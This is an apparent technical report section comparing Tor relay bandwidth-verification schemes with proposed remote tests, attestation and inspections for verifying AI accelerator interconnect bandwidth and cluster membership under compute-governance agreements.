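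### Delayed pings and dishonest challengers

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the ping messages are a weak point. If a prover delays its ping replies by 50 milliseconds, each challenger subtracts 50 milliseconds too much from the test time. A test that took 100 milliseconds then seems to have taken 50, which doubles the measured bandwidth.

They suggest using only nearby challengers, with a one-way travel time of at most 10 to 15 milliseconds, and running a long enough test. At 15 milliseconds each way, the prover could hide up to 30 milliseconds, which would inflate the result of a 100-millisecond test by a factor of 1.43 but that of a one-second test by only 1.03.

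The paper's appendix gives a stricter correction that allows for timing errors and lost packets. With two dishonest challengers out of ten and a timing error of up to 30 milliseconds, the multiplier is 0.425 for a 100-millisecond test and 0.695 for a one-second test. The credit of 691 Mbit/s uses the simpler multiplier of 0.75, so it lacks this protection against delayed pings.

A longer test would also measure sustained speed better. Sheng and colleagues argue that their test sends much more data than a typical rate limiter lets through in a burst. But a connection that runs at full speed for a minute before its provider slows it down would easily pass both their test and FlashFlow's.

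*Proof of Backhaul* also tests only incoming traffic, since the prover's replies are tiny. A connection with 1 Gbit/s in and 50 Mbit/s out would get the same result as one with 1 Gbit/s both ways. FlashFlow avoids this by making the relay return the test traffic.

The limit on dishonest challengers applies to the group that runs the test, and a randomly drawn group can exceed it. The live system had about 25 to 30 active challengers. If six out of 30 were dishonest, a random group of ten would include three or more of them about 31% of the time. With three, a prover could be measured at up to 1.2 times its real capacity, even after a correction for two. If dishonest challengers supplied most of the reports, they could set the median to any value.

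In an open system, one person can also enter many challengers. The protocol can't check whether two-thirds of them are independent and honest, so it has the same Sybil problem that Tor has with its relays.

### Paying relays for the data they transfer

Ghosh, Richardson, Ford and Jansen proposed TorCoin in 2014 to reward Tor relays with a digital currency. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, relays would earn money in proportion to the data they transmitted, and a proof system would establish the amount.

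Payment makes collusion more attractive. An operator who runs a client and all three relays of a circuit can pass useless data around, or just report a false total, and collect the money. Any such scheme has to keep participants from choosing their own partners. If one party runs a tenth of all clients and a tenth of all relays, and a random draw fills all four places in the circuit, that party gets all four about once in 10,000 draws. *Proof of Backhaul* draws its challengers at random for the same reason.

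Like an attested counter, such a scheme would also measure traffic and not capacity, so a fast relay with few users would earn little.

### Checking a claim of 1 Gbit/s

Suppose an operator claims, "This machine has 1 Gbit/s." The table compares the evidence from an attested relay that reports 1 Gbit/s with that from a *Proof of Backhaul* test that allows for two dishonest challengers out of ten.

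| | Attested counter | Challenge traffic |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Unaltered software handled 1 Gbit/s, from an unknown source | The connection can receive at least 691 Mbit/s from outside, if the ping times are honest |
| For how long | As long as the counter runs and there is traffic to count | About a tenth of a second |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The chip maker, the software's authors and the source of the time | At least eight of the ten challengers, and whoever picks them |

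The challenge identifies the prover only by a key and an internet address, so the operator could also cheat by giving the key to a rented server with a fast connection, which would pass the test in place of the slow machine. This resembles the version of MirageFlow in which slow relays forward their tests to a fast server.

Combining the two methods would close that gap. The enclave would hold the key, and its attested code would sign the reply only after receiving the packets itself. All the data would then have to reach that processor in time, so a rented server could help only if it had a fast connection to it. Because most of the packets would come from honest outside challengers, the operator couldn't produce the traffic on the same machine. The challengers would also time the test, so a false clock on the host wouldn't affect the result.

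## Testing an accelerator's interconnect from outside

FlashFlow and *Proof of Backhaul* send the testers' own traffic through the connection under test. A verifier can't do this with an accelerator's interconnect, because the devices at both ends belong to the prover. From outside the data centre, the verifier can only send a message and time the reply.

Nobody seems to have published a working test of an accelerator's interconnect from outside. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a timed test of where an accelerator keeps its data. A test for links would have to combine that method with the lessons from Tor and some arithmetic. The resulting design is an inference, and nobody has tried it.

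### Why the verifier can't fill the link

NVIDIA rates the direct links (NVLink) of its newest accelerator, Rubin, at 3 TB/s. That figure adds both directions, so one chip can send 1.5 TB/s, or 12,000 Gbit/s, which is about nine times the combined bandwidth of all Tor's relays.

Traudt and colleagues planned to measure the whole Tor network with three machines that had a combined bandwidth of 3 Gbit/s. A saturation test on one Rubin chip, with FlashFlow's safety margin of 2.84, would need about 34,000 Gbit/s.

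A faster internet connection wouldn't solve this. Outside traffic reaches the accelerator through its network connection, which NVIDIA rates at 0.45 TB/s, or 225 GB/s each way. That connection would fill up while the direct links were still 85% idle.

The next table shows how long each connection takes to move 100 GB in one direction. The speeds for Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor Blackwell are half the two-way figures in NVIDIA's list of NVLink generations.

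| Connection | One-way speed | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Three FlashFlow machines | 0.375 GB/s | 267 s |
| 400 Gbit/s network link | 50 GB/s | 2 s |
| Rubin, network connection | 225 GB/s | 0.44 s |
| Hopper, direct links | 450 GB/s | 0.22 s |
| Blackwell, direct links | 900 GB/s | 0.11 s |
| Rubin, direct links | 1,500 GB/s | 0.07 s |

### Timing a known volume of data

Instead of supplying the traffic, the verifier can set the two accelerators a task that they can't finish until a known volume of data has crossed the link between them. If *D* bytes must cross a link that carries at most *B* bytes per second, the task takes a time *t* of at least *D*/*B*. Turned round, this gives the verifier a minimum for the bandwidth:

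$$B\ge\frac{D}{t}.$$

Suppose an owner claims to have two Blackwell accelerators joined by NVLink, and the task requires sending 100 GB from one to the other. At NVLink's 900 GB/s, the transfer takes 0.11 seconds. If the chips are in separate racks, connected by a 400 Gbit/s network link, it takes at least 2 seconds. A correct answer after half a second would prove a bandwidth of at least 200 GB/s and rule out the slower link.

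The measured time also includes the round trip over the internet. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds between a rented Blackwell accelerator and the nearest measuring point, which would hardly affect the result. For a verifier on another continent, the round trip might take 100 milliseconds. The fast pair's answer would then arrive after 0.21 seconds, proving 474 GB/s, and the slow pair's after 2.1 seconds, proving 48 GB/s. The fast pair's proven bandwidth falls by almost half but is still about ten times the slow pair's.

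The verifier should not subtract the internet delay to get a more accurate figure, because the prover could exaggerate that delay, as in *Proof of Backhaul*. If the verifier subtracts nothing, extra delay from any cause can only lower the measured bandwidth.

The large volume makes the difference in speed visible from outside. Alpay and Alpay found that a memory access takes 15.5 nanoseconds longer when it crosses between the two halves of a Blackwell B200, but they measured this with a program running on the chip, using the chip's clock. Even the shortest internet round trip in their study was about 50,000 times longer than this extra delay.

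### Making sure the data has to cross

*D* must be the minimum amount of data needed to do the task. The hardest part of the design is choosing a task for which this minimum is large.

Suppose the verifier sends the first accelerator a 32-byte seed, tells it to expand the seed into 100 GB of random-looking numbers, and asks for a result that the second accelerator must compute from those numbers. The first accelerator can forward the seed, and the second can expand it into the same 100 GB. Only 32 bytes have to cross the link, so a correct answer after 0.11 seconds proves a bandwidth of only 288 bytes per second.

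The verifier can still use a seed if it keeps the seed secret. It would generate the 100 GB itself and upload the data before the test. The upload would take the three FlashFlow machines about four and a half minutes. The prover would see only random data that it couldn't compress or regenerate. The verifier could delete its own copy and recreate it from the seed to check an answer.

Uploading the data in advance creates another problem, because the owner then has time to copy it to the second accelerator over even a slow link. The verifier therefore has to fill the second accelerator's memory with different random data, so that there is no room for a copy. If space for *M* bytes remains, the verifier can count on only the rest having to cross:

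$$B\ge\frac{D-M}{t}.$$

With 40 GB free, the same 0.11 seconds would prove 540 GB/s instead of 900. The calculation must also include the server's main memory, since a copy there might be quick to reach. A Rubin system can have 1.5 TB of main memory for each pair of accelerators, compared with 576 GB in the pair itself. *Proof of Backhaul* makes the same kind of correction by counting only packets that could not have bypassed the connection.

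The task must also require data from both accelerators. If the verifier asked only for a hash of the first accelerator's data, that accelerator could compute the hash itself, and only a few dozen bytes would cross the link. A better task would pair small pieces of data from one memory with small pieces from the other, in a random order that the verifier reveals at the start. The verifier would ask for a hash over all the pairs, so one piece of every pair would have to cross the link.

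The owner can choose which piece to send, so with 100 GB on each side, 50 GB could go in each direction at the same time. A Blackwell pair would then finish in 0.056 seconds, so the verifier should compare the result with the link's two-way bandwidth of 1,800 GB/s. The verifier can work out the correct answer before the test starts because it chooses the order and knows the data.

### A working test of memory

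Monfared and colleagues tested whether a remote party could detect that someone was using an accelerator for undeclared work. They placed a 60 GB block of random data in an H100's memory. A challenger sent fresh random numbers at random intervals of up to two minutes, and the accelerator had to combine them with the block in a hash that requires a lot of memory access. The challenger checked the answer and the time it took.

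The experiment compared 550 measurements with the block either in the accelerator's own memory or in the server's main memory, where reading it required a transfer over the slower PCIe connection. The response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to distinguish. When the accelerator also ran a language model too large to fit in its memory alongside the block, part of the block moved to main memory and the responses slowed noticeably.

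The researchers estimate the delay as *D*/*B*, the size of the block divided by the bandwidth of the slower path. Their numbers show why *D* has to be exact. An H100's PCIe connection carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so 60 GB should take 0.94 seconds. If the delay was close to 350 milliseconds, only about 22 GB can have crossed. Dividing the full 60 GB by that delay would give 171 GB/s, 2.7 times what the connection can carry. An error of that size doesn't matter for a test that only has to distinguish two places, but it would invalidate a bandwidth measurement.

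Monfared and colleagues write that their measurements are not a cryptographic proof, and they leave error rates and exact thresholds to future work. They also accept that an owner could pass the work to another accelerator of the same model. A test of interconnect links couldn't allow that substitution, because the tester has to know which chip holds which data.

### What the Tor attacks require of the test

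Unlike TorFlow's formula, *D*/*t* doesn't depend on anything the prover reports, as long as the verifier uses its own clock and ignores the accelerators' traffic counters. The formula should also leave out the manufacturer's specification. According to the Hungarian trade press report *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (PCWPlus, 2026), NVIDIA lowered Rubin's official NVLink figure from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. A verifier who had relied on the earlier figure would have overstated every chip's bandwidth by 20%.

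The test should be unannounced, like FlashFlow's, because advance notice would give the owner time to borrow better-connected hardware. A transfer of this size can't be disguised, but the owner gains little by recognising it once it has begun. For tests to be a surprise, the random data has to stay in memory between them. The 60 GB block took up three-quarters of a standard H100's memory, although Monfared and colleagues found that it hardly slowed models that fitted in the rest.

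A test lasting a tenth of a second is also a poor measure of sustained speed, which was the objection to FlashFlow's half-minute tests. In 30 seconds, a Blackwell accelerator could send 27 TB, over 140 times the memory of a B200, so the accelerators would have to exchange the same data in many rounds. The answer from each round would set the order for the next, to prevent them from working ahead. The verifier would send one message at the start and receive one answer at the end, so an internet delay of 100 milliseconds would lower the measured speed by only 0.3%.

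FlashFlow only spot-checks the returned data. In an interconnect test, one final hash can cover all the data in every round, so leaving out any piece would make the hash wrong.

Finally, the verifier has to test all the claimed accelerators at the same time, as with relays that share a machine. Otherwise eight servers sharing one 50 GB/s connection to the next rack would appear to have 400 GB/s in total. An honest owner's servers might share a connection too, because networks between racks often can't carry full traffic from every server at once.

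Loading the data for a joint test could take days or months for a large cluster. At 100 GB per accelerator, a Rubin rack of 72 needs 7.2 TB, which the three FlashFlow machines would upload in a little over five hours. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 10 PB, which would take about 309 days with the same machines or 2.3 days over a 400 Gbit/s connection. A device inside the data centre could load the data faster, but the verifier would need physical access and a way to protect the device from the owner.

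### Where the comparison with Tor weakens

A relay usually has one connection to the internet, and FlashFlow fills it with traffic. Two accelerators may have several routes between them, including direct links, network cards and PCIe, and the prover can use all of them during the test. The test therefore gives a minimum for the total rate at which data can move from one chip to the other, but doesn't show which links carried it. The total rate is more useful than the route for judging whether the chips could train a model together.

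The time also includes work other than moving data. Each accelerator has to read its memory and compute hashes, and if the hashing is slower than the link, the test will understate the link's bandwidth. Memory speed is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since a Rubin chip reads its memory at 19.2 TB/s, almost 13 times its one-way link speed. A fast enough hash may be harder to find. A FlashFlow test, by contrast, is meant to capture the processor's limit as well.

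Unlike relays in a FlashFlow test, accelerators whose links and memory are full of test data can't do much other work. A test of 30 seconds a day would take up only 0.035% of their time, so the memory they have to reserve all day is the greater overhead.

The test also assumes that the two blocks of data are in different accelerators, so the verifier needs separate evidence of which devices form the cluster.

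### A slow answer proves nothing

Because a timed test gives only a lower bound on bandwidth, it can't expose an owner who understates a link's bandwidth. If the answer arrives after 2 seconds, the link may carry only 50 GB/s, or it may carry 900 GB/s and the owner may have slowed it down. A second cable that the owner leaves unused during the test doesn't affect the result. Under an agreement that forbids fast links between groups of chips, an owner would have a strong reason to make its links look slow.

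Alpay and Alpay describe the same asymmetry in location checks. A host can delay its reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the machine is near the measuring point, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

Memory is easier to bound from above than bandwidth, because a chip's total memory is fixed. If the verifier's data fills 60 GB of an 80 GB chip, a hidden model can use at most the other 20 GB. A verifier could similarly try to use up a link's capacity by keeping it full of test traffic, but this would stop the owner's legitimate work and still miss any link the verifier didn't know about.

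### Proposals to limit interconnect bandwidth

Several proposals depend on proving that links are slow. O'Gara and colleagues discuss two ways to stop unauthorised actors from building large training clusters. The first groups a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside and severely restricted links to everything outside. The second sets an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect, or on the total bandwidth between them.

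*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out the first idea in detail for existing data centres. It suggests pods of 128 accelerators with the usual fast links inside each pod but only 1 Mbit/s between pods, where 400 Gbit/s would be normal. The aim is that each pod can run a finished model (inference) but not usefully train a large model with other pods.

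The limit works because training moves far more data between pods than inference does. In data-parallel training, a common method, each pod has a copy of the model and works on different examples. After every batch, the pods exchange gradients, the proposed corrections to the model's parameters. During inference, only text has to go in and out of each pod. Scher and Thiergart base their example on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

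| Use of a pod | Calculation | Bandwidth needed each way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 405 billion gradients of 2 bytes every 6.2 s | 131 GB/s |
| Training adapted to slow links | 10,000 times less data | 13.1 MB/s |
| Text inference | 40,000 tokens (word pieces) per second at 17 bits each | 85 KB/s |

They set the limit at 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s), which is enough for inference but only about a hundredth of what the adapted training needs.

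The factor of 10,000 is a rough estimate that assumes pods exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. In one experiment, a model with 150 million parameters trained about as well when its copies exchanged updates only every 500 steps. In another, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse with exchanges every 125 steps. A third experiment compressed gradients 117-fold without harm, but only when adjusting a model that was already trained. Nobody had shown that the two savings could be multiplied for a model of Llama's size.

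If researchers cut the bandwidth that training needs by another factor of 100, to 131 KB/s, the proposed limit would hardly slow it. The verifier could then lower the limit somewhat, because the text sent during inference compresses well. Scher and Thiergart think a token could take less than one bit instead of 17, which would reduce the bandwidth inference needs to about 5 KB/s.

They also consider pipeline training, in which each pod holds a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Even so, under the limit, a model designed for pipeline training would process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if its bandwidth needs were cut a hundredfold, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training.

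The limit would also inconvenience honest users. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. Pods that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows.

### Why the limits need inspectors

Scher and Thiergart propose to check the limit through inspections and monitoring rather than a remote speed test. Inspectors would visit data centres at random times, and security cameras would watch the cables and the position of each switch. The verifier would also monitor the supply of networking equipment, so that nobody could pass off a fast cable as a slow one. This would not require access to the owner's code, data or models.

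The inspectors also have to rule out hidden connections. A radio link at the speed of a 5G phone, about 500 Mbit/s, would carry almost five times the 13.1 MB/s that the adapted training needs. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

They rate the plan as highly feasible and expect it could be ready in less than two years, though someone would have to build switches whose setting an inspector can verify. The limits would be easy to remove if a country left the agreement, and they could lose their effect if most training compute went into generating example data, since pods could do that work as ordinary inference.

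A remote test could still reveal a violation if the owner answered sooner than the permitted bandwidth allows. Sending 1 GB from one pod to another at 1 Mbit/s takes 2.2 hours, so a correct answer within a minute would prove that a faster link exists. But an owner could hide that link by waiting before answering.

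## Showing which accelerators belong to one cluster

A timed link test measures how fast data moves between two blocks of memory, but it can't show which accelerators hold those blocks. Suppose an owner tells a verifier that eight racks, each with 72 accelerators, form one cluster. The owner is making three claims: each of the 576 listed devices is genuine, they are all connected now, and no unlisted device is connected to them.

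An owner who wants a cluster to look larger has a reason to make the first two claims falsely. An owner who wants a training run to look smaller has a reason to leave devices off the list, which makes the third claim false. The table shows how far four kinds of evidence support each claim.

| Evidence | Listed devices are genuine | Listed devices are joined now | No unlisted device is joined |
|---|---|---|---|
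| Signed list | No | No | No |
| Device attestation | Yes, if the keys are safe | Only inside a server whose switches report their connections | Only for those same switches |
| Joint speed test | No, but it limits how many can be missing | Yes, during the test | No |
| Physical inspection | Yes, for the devices inspected | Shows the cables, not what they carry | Yes, for the rooms and cables inspected |

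### Signed lists

A signed membership list is the equivalent of a Tor family certificate. Signatures from the owner and each device's key confirm the listing, but they don't show that the devices share a network or even a building. An owner can also leave devices off the list, just as a Tor operator can leave relays undeclared.

The list commits the owner to a claim before testing starts, so an owner who has named 576 devices can't reduce the number after a bad result. The verifier also needs to compare the lists for different clusters, because the same rack could appear in two of them and pass a separate test for each.

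### What NVIDIA's hardware attests

NVIDIA fuses a key into each accelerator during manufacture, and the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this supports confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company running the machine. Before using an accelerator, the customer can request an attestation of its identity, firmware and settings. This attestation is good evidence for the first claim.

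Attesting many devices as one system is harder than attesting one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of chip locations and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, asked how to remotely attest a fixed group of chips. They noted that the H100 had encryption hardware only for its PCIe connection, to protect one accelerator at a time.

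NVIDIA has since extended the protection to larger groups.

| System | Devices covered | Traffic on the direct links |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper server | 8 accelerators, 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell server | Up to 8 accelerators | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 accelerators, 36 main processors | Encrypted |

The last row comes from VentureBeat, which calls the Vera Rubin rack the first to offer confidential computing across all its processors and direct links. The eight-accelerator modes already existed in April 2026, when the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that confidential computing didn't work across several accelerators.

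For the Hopper server, NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a tool that comes close to a membership check. It counts the accelerators and switches, collects and checks a signed report from each, and then checks that they are connected in the expected arrangement. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, eight accelerators and four switches pass every stage.

A switch's report can also contain an identifier for each of its connections to accelerators, according to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*. If all the switches in a server supplied these identifiers, a verifier could see whether an unlisted accelerator was attached to one of them. But the identifiers are optional and cover only direct links. NVIDIA's list of signed measurements for the switches in its GB200 rack, a Blackwell system, includes firmware and start-up settings but not which accelerators are attached.

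These checks also cover only small groups of accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would consist of 12,500 servers of eight or 1,389 racks of 72. A verifier could attest each group separately and still not know whether the groups belonged to one cluster.

In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both from NVIDIA, listed attesting a whole rack as a challenge. They also listed binding separate components together so that one device can't stand in for another or pass along its answers. This problem is much like those in Tor.

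A verifier who relies on this technology has to do two more things. First, it has to supply a fresh random number for every report and check that the signed answer contains it. In the sample run, the tool generates these numbers itself, and a newer version can load switch reports from a user-provided file. That is convenient for an owner checking its own server, but an outsider needs proof that the reports are new.

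The second is to protect the hardware from its owner. NVIDIA's design guards against basic physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated ones out of scope. A cluster's owner has the chips in its own building for years. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand determined attackers, and note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products. Attestation therefore needs tamper-evident enclosures and random inspections to back it up.

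### Eight registered racks, one present

Suppose the owner of the eight registered racks now has only one, and the other seven are elsewhere, perhaps resold. If that one rack answers for all eight, the problem is the same as one machine answering for many Tor relays.

If the register identifies racks by keys stored in ordinary software, the remaining rack can answer under all eight names. Keys fused into the chips are much better, but they prove only that the missing chips still exist somewhere and can sign. The verifier therefore has to make sure that the chip that signs an answer also did the work.

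Suppose the verifier sends each rack a new calculation that would keep it fully busy for 10 seconds, and accepts answers that arrive within 11 seconds. The next table shows how many racks the owner gets credit for if the one remaining rack does all the work.

| Racks tested at once | Racks credited | Accelerators credited | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 576 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 288 | 4 |
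| 4 | 2 | 144 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 72 | 1 |

A single rack answering under eight names passes every test if the names are tested one at a time. Only one answer arrives in time if they are all tested at once, because the rack needs 80 seconds to do all eight calculations.

Testing the links between one pair of racks at a time would make the error worse. If two names belong to the same rack, the data never leaves it, so the supposed link between racks looks extremely fast. A better test would have all eight racks work at once, with each needing data from the others in every round. Timely answers would then show that eight racks' worth of hardware exists and is connected.

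A joint test is much less sensitive when only a few racks are missing. If *k* of *N* racks are absent and the others share their work, a ten-second test takes

$$t = 10\cdot\frac{N}{N-k}\ \text{seconds}.$$

With one of eight racks missing, the time is 11.4 seconds, just over the 11-second limit. With one of 100 missing, it is 10.1 seconds, and the cluster passes. The limit does not detect a shortfall below 9.1%, or about 9,100 accelerators in a cluster of 100,000.

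Inspectors can find smaller gaps by looking for devices chosen at random from the list. If a share *f* of the devices is missing, a sample of *n* finds at least one gap with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. If 1% are missing, a sample of 300 is enough for a 95% chance of finding a gap. If seven of eight racks are missing, checking any two is certain to reveal a gap. Baker and colleagues propose random checks of this kind throughout a chip's life, from manufacture to destruction.

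Alpay and Alpay's method could help identify accelerators that give their users no attestation. Their program measures how long each part of a chip takes to reach each region of its memory, and the resulting pattern is a stable fingerprint. If the verifier tested every accelerator named in eight racks and found only the same 72 fingerprints, it would know that only one rack was responding. They designed the method for customers who rent a chip and run the program themselves, so a verifier would need assurance that the owner hadn't altered the program.

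### Fixed sets of chips

Sampling from the list can't reveal an unlisted device. O'Gara and colleagues describe how to avoid this problem by building chips that work only with devices in an authorised group. The third claim then depends on how the listed chips behave, which attestation can help check.

Their fixed sets and adjustable caps could both work this way. In a fixed set, the chips would test for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they found any. Under an adjustable cap, each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and a regulator would have to authorise any change to the cap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that handle model weights to check each other's identity in a similar way, without relying on the host computer.

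It is unclear which component should enforce the limit. A server's main processor can detect its own connections but may have no information about the cluster's layout, and a network card or switch can detect only its direct neighbours. Management software can show the operator much more, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it would resist tampering. They suggest encrypting everything that leaves an accelerator and issuing keys only for permitted partners.

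Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems now have much of the encryption hardware. But NVIDIA built it to protect customers' data, and in the process Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the accelerator and its driver agree on a key between themselves. A regulator would need a separate system for issuing keys.

Nearly every chip would also have to obey the rule. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to connect two supposedly separate clusters, because copies of a model that train in parallel need to share only their averaged gradients. Even a 1% failure rate could therefore let whole clusters connect. The limit also has to cover every route out of the group, including PCIe.

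Replacing broken chips makes it harder to keep the wrong devices out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, based on Meta's records of training Llama 3. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators has a failure about every 29 days, and a cluster of 100,000 has 48 a day. If every failure required a new chip, someone would have to authorise 48 membership changes a day in the larger cluster, and each could admit the wrong device. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question.

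### Monitoring traffic at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre instead of every chip inside it. Their design puts a device on each external data connection. The device removes places in the traffic where the owner could hide a message, computes hashes of the contents, and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data.

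The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

This would make it hard to secretly use accelerators elsewhere for the work, since their traffic would have to cross the boundary, but it would not reveal an unlisted accelerator inside. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared hardware out of scope and assume that someone else is physically monitoring the site. They plan separate monitors for traffic between the accelerators.

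Nobody has built the device yet, and some hidden communication would still be possible with it. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators serving users at full capacity could hide about 40 Mbit/s of data in its models' answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The researchers expect to reduce this rate by making models' outputs exactly repeatable, so that a verifier could detect any change.

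### Hardware that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters as a part of verification separate from checking how declared clusters are used. They consider hidden clusters inside known data centres and hidden clusters at separate sites.

Inspectors can help most with the first case. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities, including during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres and adding tamper-evident cameras. For separate sites, they suggest using information from whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence agencies and records of where chips went.

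Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden hardware is the first part of verification to fail as the relevant clusters get smaller. They measure cluster size by the number of H100 accelerators with the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant unusually large for the building |
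| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators can't be ruled out.

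Sales records give a rough idea of how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000, so a complete check of one cluster reveals little about what other chips its owner may have.

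### Idle time, faults, secrecy and refusals

A joint test stops the whole cluster. If stopping, testing and restarting takes ten minutes, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators loses about 16,700 accelerator-hours. Monthly tests would take up 0.02% of the cluster's time, and daily tests 0.7%. Monthly tests therefore seem practical, with random inspections in between. Large training runs already stop often. Meta's run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. A verifier could hold some tests during such breaks, as long as it chose which breaks to use.

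Honest clusters will sometimes fail a test because of faults or maintenance. With 48 failures a day and repairs that take one day, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be missing about 48 at any time. If each failure took a whole rack offline, the cluster would be missing about 3,500, or 3.5%. In either case, it would still meet the 11-second limit in the earlier example.

Repeated tests can separate faulty racks from absent ones. A rack that is out of use 3.5% of the time has about one chance in 24,000 of missing three tests held weeks apart, while an absent rack misses all three. If results remain unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then carrying out a focused investigation. Stronger steps would include more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

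Owners will also worry about revealing secrets. A joint test can use random data, so it need not involve the owner's models. The membership list reveals how much hardware the owner has, but Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the hardware is doing. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. In the traffic-monitoring design, an optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave. Inspectors see more than a remote test would reveal, and in nuclear arms control the host country's representatives accompany them throughout.

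An owner may refuse a test. If the owner is trying to prove something, such as that exported chips are still where they should be, a refusal just leaves the claim unproved. Under an agreement that limits cluster size, a refusal could hide a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can, or making the refusal itself a breach. The agreement would also need to say how much notice an owner gets and which faults justify a delay.
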